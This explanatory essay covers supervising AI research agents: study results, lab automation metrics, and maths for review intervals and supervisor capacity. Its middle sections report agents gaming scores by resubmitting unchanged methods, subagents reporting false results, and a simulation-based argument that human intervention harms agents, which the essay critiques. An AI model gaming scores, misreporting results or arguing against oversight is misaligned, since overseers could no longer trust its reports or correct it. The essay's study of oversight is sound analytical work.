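In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents nearly complete operational autonomy on questions that had no ready-made score. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for analysing tables was built for.

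For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's two papers as conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

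When early experiments failed, the agents dropped ambitious ideas after only weak tests on small or artificial data sets. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for couldn't work. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

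The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own review step never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. If this is typical, a supervisor can help more by deciding which criticism should change the project than by finding more flaws.

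Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times: to get around a software bug, to give the agents an extra day, and to ask for more readable papers. None of these interventions steered the science. Because the study has no comparison group with a scientific supervisor, it can't show how much steering would have helped. An expert's advice might have rescued the first project after five hours, or the agent might have handled that advice as badly as it handled the reviews.

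Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. But they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw similar failures. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best one properly.

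### Why a clear score may matter

Chen and colleagues used the same model and reported much better results, so the model's general ability can't explain the difference. Their agents probably did better because they received a score after every attempt. A bad idea wasted little more than half an hour of training, and the agents didn't need good judgement to see that it had failed.

A reliable score also makes it worthwhile to try many methods. Suppose each method has only a 2% chance of being good. If an agent tries 150 methods, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is good (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), and the agent can use the score to find it. An agent without a score has to choose by its own judgement, and the other 149 attempts may only make that choice harder.

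*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes a worse possibility. On tasks where people can't easily judge the answer, both they and the agents may miss systematic errors in research that looks convincing. The researchers on the two NeurIPS papers could recognise poor work because they had spent months on the same questions, and most supervisors won't have that advantage.

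Giving agents a score to improve can lead them to cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better result by chance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. They did find five cases of subagents reporting false results, all of which the main agent caught.

The two studies also set different standards. Chen's agents had to improve a model on benchmarks that people had chosen. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average, but the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also too high because it was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Kirgis's agents had to persuade experts that they had found something worth publishing. To separate the effect of having a benchmark score from the effect of the standard,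 someone could give agents the question about detecting changed data twice, once with a fixed benchmark and once without, and have the same experts judge both papers.

### What a count of interventions can show

Two case studies of long projects describe how people intervened. In one, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people wrote the research brief and left the agent to choose hypotheses, write code and interpret results. When progress stalled, they told it to try structural changes before adjusting more settings. They also made it reread its research log at the start of each session.

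*MatHarness* (2026), which covers a project in materials science, separates two kinds of human work:

H = H_cap + H_run.

H_cap covers corrections that people make once and save as instructions for later runs, such as how to resume an interrupted calculation. H_run covers what people must do in every run, such as setting the objective. If the saved corrections take 20 interventions and each run needs 2 more, the first run takes 22, but the average over ten runs is 4. The average will rise again if new kinds of project need new corrections.

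These intervention counts can make an agent look more autonomous than it is. One intervention in the materials project moved computing time to a different set of calculations, and another broadened the study's thesis. Two decisions of that size may shape a project more than 20 technical corrections would. We can't tell from either case study what the interventions added, because neither includes a comparison project without them.

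OpenAI's data on its own researchers raise a similar problem. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. The company takes this as a sign that agents still need a good deal of steering. That may be true, but the figure covers only successful tasks, and we also need to know how often people intervened in failed ones.

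Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, and people intervened in 24 of those 40. Both rows of this invented example fit OpenAI's statement.

| Failed tasks with an intervention | Success with an intervention | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| 48 of 60 | 24 of 72 (33%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| 12 of 60 | 24 of 36 (67%) | 16 of 64 (25%) |

In the first row interventions look harmful, and in the second they look very useful. Neither row would be enough to tell whether the interventions caused the difference. People tend to step in when a task is going badly, which makes interventions look worse than they are, but they also abandon hopeless tasks without intervening, which makes interventions look better. OpenAI could learn more by choosing some low-risk tasks at random and asking researchers not to intervene in them.

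### The pace of a whole laboratory

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures how much agents at the company do on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A separate set of figures describes how fast the company's models improve.

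The index measures autonomy but not its effect on output. A laboratory could raise its score by letting agents lead work that was already easy, without getting any additional usable results. It could also gain a lot from AI while people still led every project.

METR measured output more directly by examining Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, at the company's invitation. It published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

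METR was confident that faster growth in computing hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

But METR's estimate covers every use of AI, including help with tasks that a person leads. Anthropic's staff told METR, according to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, that the gains came mainly from AI assistance and not from fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This is consistent with the index, which shows that Claude was leading almost none of the work in February, four months after the faster period began. METR gives only one average for the whole period, so most of the acceleration may have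 come after February, but the two sets of figures can't show that greater autonomy caused it.

Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of another staff survey because of the survey's small sample and question framing.

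Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the laboratory as a whole may have sped up by less. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole process becomes only about 1.85 times as fast.

METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, where agents may improve faster than they do at open-ended research. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for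 such work but accepts access to their models.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that no single measure can capture automation or its effects. They recommend tracking several, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in important decisions and how many of its errors get past human review. They say there is little data on how many errors get past review. Without that data, a laboratory can't tell whether more autonomous work has produced more usable results or more undetected mistakes.

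### Can intervention make an agent worse?

Ramirez and Plajutin claim that frequent intervention may harm an agent's work, much as micromanagement can harm a person's, and they call this an "intervention penalty". In their simulation, how often people intervened could predict a drop in performance better than the remaining differences in the agents' ability could. They conclude that capable software agents should work within a structure of rules, without people overseeing each action.

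A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, but it can't show that real agents behave that way. If it assumes that each interruption sets the agent back, more interruptions will lead to worse results. The comparison with micromanaging people is also doubtful, because much of the harm there comes from lost motivation, which is a minor concern with agents.

Interruptions could also do damage by making an agent lose track of what it was doing or by giving it an instruction that conflicts with an earlier one. Something similar to the first problem could have arisen in Kirgis's study, where a software bug kept forcing the agents to restart with only a short summary of the problem and their saved files. This happened 14 times in one project and 5 times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues saw no meaningful effect on quality, but two projects with different questions can't rule one out.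 In *ProSoftArena*, people's takeovers raised success and reduced the number of steps, so any harm from interruption there was smaller than the benefit.

### Has anyone traced the whole curve?

Most of these studies compare only two levels of direction, which isn't enough to find a peak. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) has a more suitable design. Its research system can run in seven modes, and its developers say they tested all of them. Five of the modes differ in how often people take part:

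- Full-Auto runs without human input.
- Gate-Only pauses after the literature search, after the experiment design and for a final quality check.
- CoPilot involves people at six important decisions, including the choice of hypothesis.
- Thorough pauses at the end of every phase.
- Step-by-Step needs approval at every stage.

Of the other two modes, one keeps only the early interventions from CoPilot and the other keeps only the late ones. The developers argue that full automation lowers quality where a decision needs expert judgement, while approval at every step uses up the time that automation saves. They therefore expect the best results somewhere in between.

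The modes differ in more than autonomy, however. In CoPilot, people help to develop the hypothesis and write the paper, while in Step-by-Step they approve the system's work. If CoPilot came out best, the reason could be the ideas people contribute rather than the freedom the agent has. The argument also combines two kinds of loss, since too little direction makes the research worse, while too much may only make it slower and more expensive. Quality scores could therefore rise all the way to Step-by-Step while usable results per dollar fell.

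None of these studies shows how research agents' output changes across the full range of autonomy. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the kind of help the same, vary only how often people give it, and count the hours they spend as an input.

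## How often to review an agent's work

A supervisor can calculate a sensible review interval if she knows how much time and effort a review takes, how often the agent goes wrong, and how much she loses while a mistake goes unnoticed. She doesn't need to know the best overall level of autonomy. Computer engineers solved almost the same problem in the 1970s, when they worked out how often a long-running program should save its work.

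### The square-root rule

Let c be the cost of one review and τ the review interval in hours of work. As before, λ is the error rate per hour. Let w be the loss for each hour the agent works after an error. The cost and the loss must be in the same unit, such as hours of the supervisor's time.

She pays c once every τ hours, which comes to c/τ per hour of work. An error is about equally likely to begin at any point between two reviews, so it goes unnoticed for τ/2 hours on average and wastes wτ/2. With λ errors per hour, the waste comes to λwτ/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is

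c/τ + λwτ/2.

A longer interval lowers the cost of reviewing and raises the cost of wasted work. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/τ² + λw/2, is zero, which gives the best interval:

τ* = √(2c/(λw)).

Suppose that in the filter project a review takes a quarter of an hour (c = 0.25) and the agent goes wrong about once in ten hours (λ = 0.1). Each hour of misdirected work wastes the equivalent of half an hour of the supervisor's time (w = 0.5), mostly because of the computing it uses. The best interval is then √(0.5/0.05) = √10, or about 3.2 hours. The table gives the losses in minutes of her time per hour of the agent's work.

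| Review interval | Reviewing | Wasted work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15.0 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 hours | 7.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| 3.2 hours | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 6 hours | 2.5 | 9.0 | 11.5 |

At the best interval, the cost of reviews equals the cost of work done after unnoticed mistakes. A supervisor can use this without a good estimate of λ. If she spends more on reviews over a month than she loses to such work, she is probably reviewing too often.

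A record of thirty tasks gives her only a rough estimate of λ, but the interval doesn't need to be exact. An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%, and her estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of four to put her that far off.

The square root also means that the best review interval grows more slowly than the agent's error rate falls. If the error rate halves to 0.05, the best interval grows from 3.2 to 4.5 hours, a factor of only 1.4. To review ten times less often, the supervisor would need an agent with an error rate a hundred times lower.

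The formula is an approximation that works when errors are rare within an interval. It slightly overstates the waste, because it counts a second error in work that has already gone wrong. Without this simplification, the best interval in the example is about 3.6 hours, but reviewing every 3.2 hours is almost as good.

### Crashes and silent errors

*A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) derived this rule for computers that crashed at random. After a crash, a program that saves its state at regular checkpoints loses only the work since the last one, on average half an interval. On a machine Young knew, a checkpoint took 15 seconds and failures came about 14.7 hours apart, so the best interval was 21 minutes. Engineers have used the rule for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

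Young assumed that somebody notices a failure at once. An agent's mistake usually stays hidden until someone looks, so the supervisor loses the work done after the mistake rather than before it. The average loss is still half the interval between reviews, but only if she can tell where the mistake began and keep everything before that point.

If the supervisor can't recover the work the agent did before an error, she has to throw away everything since the last good review. Engineers face this problem with silent errors, such as a flipped bit that corrupts a calculation without stopping it. In *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2017) show that the factor of 2 then disappears from the formula for the best interval. In the filter project, that interval shrinks from 3.2 to 2.2 hours, and the total time taken by reviews and lost work rises from 9.5 to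 13.4 minutes per hour of work. A clear log and regular saved versions are therefore worth up to four minutes of the supervisor's time for every hour the agent works.

Some errors also take up time that doesn't depend on when she finds them, such as the time needed to explain the correction and restart the run. This doesn't change the best interval between reviews. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, found the same for a delay in detecting errors that doesn't depend on the interval. They showed that such a delay adds the same average time to every error whatever the schedule, contrary to an earlier analysis that had concluded it calls for longer intervals.

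Frequent review helps with harm that grows while nobody notices. If an agent deletes a shared data set, however, the harm is done within a second, and hourly review prevents no more of it than daily review. The supervisor can reduce that kind of harm only by limiting what the agent can do or requiring approval beforehand.

### Cheap labour and expensive mistakes

The rule helps compare people with agents because it depends on the product of λ and w. An agent that makes more mistakes than a person may still need fewer reviews if its wasted hours cost much less. The table uses invented figures and assumes every review costs $25. Hours measure how long the work would take a person.

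| Worker | Errors per hour | Loss per hour after an error | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist paid $60 an hour | 0.1 | $60 | 2.9 hours |
| Agent using $5 of computing an hour | 0.1 | $5 | 10 hours |
| The same agent with more errors | 0.4 | $5 | 5 hours |
| Agent launching training runs at $50 an hour | 0.1 | $50 | 3.2 hours |
| Agent whose results other teams build on | 0.1 | $500 | 1 hour |

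An agent that reads papers and drafts code can thus work much longer between reviews than a scientist, even if it goes wrong four times as often. This advantage disappears when the agent controls expensive equipment or when others rely on its results. A supervisor should also count delay as part of w, because a wasted day may matter far more just before a deadline than months earlier, even if the computing is cheap.

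The intervals in this table are in human working time. Agents work faster than people, so the actual time between reviews can be much shorter. If an agent does ten hours of human work in one hour, the supervisor in the second row should review its work every hour.

The damage from a mistake that contaminates later work may also grow faster than in proportion to time. A faulty test might affect one experiment today, five tomorrow and twenty the day after. If the damage grows with the square of the time since the error, halving the agent's error rate lengthens the best interval between reviews by a factor of only 1.26, instead of 1.4.

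### When reviews miss errors

So far we have assumed that every review catches every error, which no real supervisor can manage. How she should handle the errors she misses depends on why she misses them.

Suppose each review catches an error with probability r, and a missed error has the same chance of being caught next time. An error then goes uncaught for τ(1/r − 1/2) hours on average. If r is 0.5, that is 1.5τ, three times as long as with perfect reviews. The best interval between reviews then falls from 3.2 to 1.8 hours, and the total time lost rises from 9.5 to 16.4 minutes per hour.

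Suppose instead that the supervisor can recognise only half of the agent's errors, however often she reviews its work. She may not know, for example, that a statistical method is wrong for the data. Frequent reviews then help with only half of the errors, so the best interval rises to 4.5 hours. To catch the other half, she would do better to use the time she saves for a different kind of check or to consult a colleague who knows the method.

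Quick, imperfect checks between full reviews can also help. *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2017) analyses such checks for large computers and mentions one tool that caught about half of the errors in tests and took almost no computing time.

Suppose the filter project has an automatic check with the same performance that takes no time to run, and the supervisor discards everything since the last good review whenever she finds an error. By Cavelan and colleagues' formula, one check halfway between reviews cuts the work she has to redo by an eighth, and three evenly spaced checks cut it by about a quarter. With three, the best interval between her own reviews grows from 2.2 to 2.6 hours, and the total time spent on reviews and redone work falls by 13%. The gain is modest because the next check may also miss an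 error that one check missed. It would be smaller still if the check kept missing the same kinds of error.

### Should reviews come early?

The square-root rule spaces reviews evenly because it treats all hours of work as alike and all reviews as alike. But a long draft may take longer to review than a short one. Luo and Ding (2026) studied how this affects the best schedule in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*.

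In the model, an agent builds something, such as a paper or a web page, in T stages. A person knows what the result should be like but hasn't told the agent everything, and can review the work K times. At each review the person reads the whole draft, and the agent then revises what it has written and continues with a better idea of the aim. Between reviews, each new stage tends to be further from what the person wants than the one before. Revision multiplies the error in all the stages since the previous review by a fraction κ. Nobody corrects the stages after the final review.

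If a review takes the same effort at every stage, the best schedule spaces reviews almost evenly. Each further stage without a review adds more error than the one before, so shortening the longest gap and lengthening the shortest one reduces the total error until the two differ by at most one stage.

When longer drafts take more effort to review, lengthening an early gap between reviews adds more work than lengthening a later one. With three reviews planned, an extra stage before the first postpones all three, and the person has to read one more stage at each. An extra stage between the second and third reviews postpones only the third. Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews in the best schedule therefore never shrink as the work goes on. They call this the nonuniformity principle, and it doesn't apply to the stretch after the last review.

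Their algorithm finds the best schedule when error grows steadily and the cost of a review is proportional to the length of the draft. It needs one more number, η, which is the cost of reading one stage of the draft relative to the rate at which the error grows. The algorithm starts with one stage before each review and none after the last. It then places the remaining stages one by one wherever an extra stage costs least:

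- An extra stage before a review costs κ(d + 1) + ηm, where d is the current length of that gap and m is the number of reviews it postpones.
- An extra stage after the last review costs d + 1, because nobody will correct or read it.

With 10 stages, 3 reviews, κ = 0.5 and η = 0.6, the algorithm has seven stages to place. Each row of the table gives the cost of putting the next stage in each position.

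| Stage to place | Before review 1 | Before review 2 | Before review 3 | After review 3 | Cheapest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | After review 3 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Before review 3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | After review 3 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | Before review 3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | Before review 2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 | Before review 3 |
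| 7 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 | Before review 2 |

The gaps are 1, 3 and 4 stages, with 2 stages left after the last review, so the person should review the work after stages 1, 4 and 8. If reading took no effort (η = 0), the same method would put the reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9.

The model also gives the cost of other schedules with the same κ and η, in the units of the algorithm.

| Reviews after stages | Remaining error | Reading | Total |
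|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 0 | 55.0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 29.5 | 3.6 | 33.1 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 30.4 |
| 3, 6, 9 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 20.8 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 19.5 |
| 1, 4, 8 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 19.3 |

The best schedule is only 1% better than an almost even one (2, 5, 8). In this example, a supervisor gains far more from reviewing at all, and from not bunching reviews at the start or end, than from finding the ideal gaps between them.

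The difference would be larger if reading effort rose more steeply with the length of the draft. With κ = 0.5 and η above 6, the best plan is to review after each of the first three stages and then not again. But if the supervisor reads only what has changed since her last review, as programmers often do, the effort of a review no longer depends on the length of the whole draft. Then, at least in this model, there is no longer a reason to review more often in the early stages.

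### Two experiments with simulated supervisors

Luo and Ding tested five schedules with three reviews each, as well as a condition with no review. They used two tasks, each with ten stages. In the first, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 real conference papers from their titles and abstracts. In the second, it built 10 web pages for which a hidden document described the intended design.

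The workers, reviewers and judges were all language models. A small DeepSeek model did both tasks. A larger DeepSeek model reviewed the related-work sections after reading the real ones, and also judged the results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed and judged the web pages. The table gives average scores out of 10, with standard errors.

| Reviews after stages | Related work, 40 papers | Length read, in tokens | Web pages, 10 tasks |
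|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

Reviews helped in both tasks, but for the related-work sections their timing made no clear difference to quality. The best and worst of the five schedules are 0.20 apart, about the standard error of a single score. Late reviews required 3.5 times as much reading as the earliest ones for about the same result, which is a good reason to review early if these figures hold for people.

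Timing mattered more for the web pages. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 1.16 higher than pages with reviews bunched at the end and 1.53 higher than pages with reviews bunched at the start. Both differences are well beyond the margin of error. They scored only 0.18 higher than pages with nearly evenly spaced reviews, a difference that could easily be chance.

Luo and Ding's experiments show that bunching reviews at the end is a bad idea, but they provide little evidence about how quickly the gaps between reviews should grow. Luo and Ding take the results as support for their principle because the schedules with the best balance of quality and cost all have gaps that never shrink. But so do four of the five schedules they tested, including the one they call uniform, which has gaps of 2, 3 and 3. Only the late schedule has gaps that shrink.

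They also show that their algorithm would choose the best-scoring schedules for some values of κ and η, but they picked these values afterwards and didn't measure them. For the algorithm to choose the best related-work schedule, a review must remove at least 69% of the error, while for the best web-page schedule it must remove no more than a third. The tasks may really differ in this way, but nobody has checked.

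The most serious limitation is that the supervisors were models. A model doesn't get tired or need time to remember the project, so the length of the draft may be a poor measure of how much time and effort a review takes a person. The same model also both gave the feedback and judged the results, which favours agents that follow its preferences. Luo and Ding suggest testing the principle in scientific research.

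### Scheduling by drift

An agent's work may also get worse gradually, for example because new tasks differ more and more from the ones it handled well at first. In *Minimal Oversight* (2026), Azevedo proposes a review interval for this case. A workflow can run without a person for about

(highest sustainable quality − required quality − allowance for complexity) / loss of quality per unit of time.

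In one example, a software project can sustain a success rate of 0.86 and needs 0.75. Subtracting 0.046 from the difference to account for the project's complexity leaves a buffer of 0.064. If quality falls by 0.012 per unit of time, a person has to step in after about 5.3 units. Each part of the workflow has its own review interval, so a part that drifts quickly gets more frequent reviews than a stable one.

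Halving the drift doubles this interval, whereas halving the error rate in the square-root rule lengthens that rule's interval by a factor of 1.4. The difference arises because Azevedo sets a minimum quality and looks for the latest time to step in, while the square-root rule balances the burden of a review against the harm of waiting. Azevedo's rule suits a supervisor who has promised a certain standard, but it is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the sustainable success rate is 0.84 instead of 0.86, the interval drops from 5.3 to 3.7 units.

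The evidence for the formula comes from simulations that share its assumptions. Even in those simulations, the formula overestimated the time before intervention by about 20%. Azevedo acknowledges that he hasn't tested it in a working organisation or against strong alternatives.

His warning about records applies to any schedule. In the software example, an agent that reviews another agent's work has a success rate of 62% before correction and 90% after. A supervisor who looks only at corrected results will greatly overestimate the agent, and may cut back the corrections that produced the 90%. She should record the agent's success rate before correction and use it to set the review interval.

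### Letting the agent call for a review

Reviewing on a fixed schedule takes the same amount of the supervisor's time however uncertain the agent is. The supervisor could instead let the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain. In principle, the agent should ask when the mistake it expects to avoid would do more harm than the interruption.

Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two tests its supervisor wants. Asking takes a quarter of an hour, and choosing the wrong test would waste four hours of her time. If both tests are equally likely, asking saves two hours on average, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the agent is 97% sure, asking saves only about seven minutes, so it should go ahead without asking.

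*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a method of this kind on a benchmark of how well agents satisfy people's preferences. The method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than always asking, so asking more questions doesn't necessarily give a supervisor better results.

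The agent can also wait until it has failed before asking for help. In a crafting experiment in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), agents called an expert after a set number of failures. Raising that number from one to three cut the human share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. But on tasks with several stages, waiting too long made the agent more likely to get into a state it couldn't recover from.

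When several agents share one supervisor, each question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask. Once the agent has finished all the work it can do without that information, the best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether it searches again or asks. An agent with more work left that doesn't depend on the missing information may do better to ask sooner, which increases the demand on the supervisor.

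All these triggers depend on the agent noticing that something is wrong. In *ProSoftArena*, agents rarely asked for help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar problem in a task where one partner tells another which piece to place. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in fewer than 9% of turns. GPT-5 asked more often when a question would probably have helped, but when it worked from images it still didn't ask in 78% of those turns.

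An agent's questions therefore can't replace scheduled reviews, but they can make those reviews less frequent. Suppose that in the filter project the agent notices half of its errors at once and requests a 15-minute review each time. The scheduled interval can then grow from 3.2 to 4.5 hours. This saves the supervisor time only if false alarms come less than about once every seven hours, though she could accept more if a question took her less time than a review. None of these studies compares questions with a schedule that uses the same amount of human time, so the saving in practice is unknown.

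*AutoResearchClaw* pauses for review when its uncertainty passes a threshold, which it learns from the researcher's past decisions. It pauses more often at stages where she frequently overrules it and less often where she nearly always approves. This is sensible as long as she reads what she approves, but if she is busy and approves everything without reading it, the system will learn to stop pausing.

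Agents can also review their own work too much. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes projects in which agents kept auditing and documenting their work instead of exploring new algorithms. In one project, people had to cut back this auditing and documentation in 4 of 16 selected interventions. Because the interventions were selected, 25% isn't a reliable rate. Still, a supervisor may need to limit an agent's checks on itself as well as its freedom to act.

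The best time for a question also depends on what information the agent is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent had done 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. On a 20-hour job, the supervisor would have about two hours to correct a misunderstanding about the goal and about ten to supply a missing data set. An agent that has misunderstood the goal may not realize it needs to ask, so the supervisor should schedule a short review within the first two hours, even if the square-root rule allows a longer wait.

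## How much work one person can supervise

The square-root rule gives a review interval for one agent, but a supervisor with several agents has to fit all their reviews into the same day. In the filter project, a review takes a quarter of an hour and covers 3.2 hours of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. A supervisor who did nothing but review could therefore inspect 12.8 hours of work in an hour. That figure rises only if reviews become quicker or the agents need fewer of them, so buying more or faster agents doesn't raise it.

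How much work a supervisor can review limits what she gains from giving agents more autonomy. Agents that work alone for longer produce more, but other people can't rely on the extra results until someone has checked them.

### How many agents fit into one day

Olsen and Goodrich studied the same limit in people who control several robots at once, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called the number of robots that one person can keep working the fan-out. For research agents it is

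agents per person = unattended time / attention time + 1.

Unattended time is how long an agent can work usefully before it needs the supervisor, and attention time is how long she then spends on it. If each agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, she can attend to five others while one runs, so she can supervise six in total. If each needs 15 minutes of attention, she can supervise only three.

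More autonomy lengthens unattended time, but it raises fan-out only if attention time grows more slowly. An agent that runs for an hour and then needs 12 minutes still has a fan-out of six. Switching between projects also takes time. If the supervisor needs 3 minutes to recall the project before each 6-minute review, fan-out drops from six to four.

Faster agents can also reduce the number one person can supervise. If the agent in the filter project worked at a person's pace, it would run for 192 minutes between 15-minute reviews, and one supervisor could run 13 such agents. If it works ten times as fast, it needs a review after every 19 minutes of work, and she can run only two. In both cases, the agents do in an hour what would take a person 11 to 12 hours, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how much work she is supervising.

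The formula also doesn't measure how careful a review is. If she skims each result for 2 minutes instead of reading it for 6, her fan-out rises from 6 to 16, no matter how many mistakes she misses.

### Waiting for the reviewer

Six agents keep this supervisor fully occupied only if they need her one after another. In practice, two may finish together and then none for twenty minutes. The table gives averages for agents that run for about 30 minutes, need about 6 minutes of attention, and wait until they get it, assuming that both times vary at random (following an exponential distribution).

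| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait for a review | Reviews per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 2.3 minutes | 4.7 |
| 6 | 81% | 8.5 minutes | 8.1 |
| 12 | over 99% | 36 minutes | 10.0 |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 60 minutes | 10.0 |

Going from six agents to twelve adds fewer than two reviews per hour, and adding four more has almost no effect. With sixteen agents, each spends twice as long waiting for the supervisor as working.

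These queues can't grow without limit, because an agent waiting for a review doesn't submit anything new. If agents start their next task while they wait, or a whole team sends its work to one reviewer, the queue can get much longer. With random arrivals and review times, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average review time, where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 6 minutes, the wait is 24 minutes when she is busy 80% of the time and 54 minutes at 90%. If every review took the same time, the waits would be half as long, but they would still more than double between 80% and 90%.

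Waiting also lets mistakes do more damage, because an agent may keep building on an error while the faulty work waits for review. A supervisor who plans to spend all day reviewing should expect long delays. She can avoid most of them by running fewer agents than the fan-out formula allows.

### What OpenAI's researchers do

By OpenAI's own figures, many of its researchers already run more agents than they could review closely. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that over two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once at their peak in October 2026, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. Agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May.

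A researcher who works five days a week would have about 64 hours of agent work to supervise each working day. If she spent half of an eight-hour day reviewing it, she would have just under 4 minutes for each hour of agent work. That may be enough for an agent that watches a training run, but it is very little for one that designs experiments.

Peak figures overstate the everyday load. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some researchers told OpenAI that agents still produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. The figures show how many agents people start, but we would also need to know how much of the agents' work those people read.

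### When output outgrows review

Software companies have better records of this, because programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is added to the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company whose technical head had asked engineers to double their merged pull requests using AI. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

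Not all of that is due to AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

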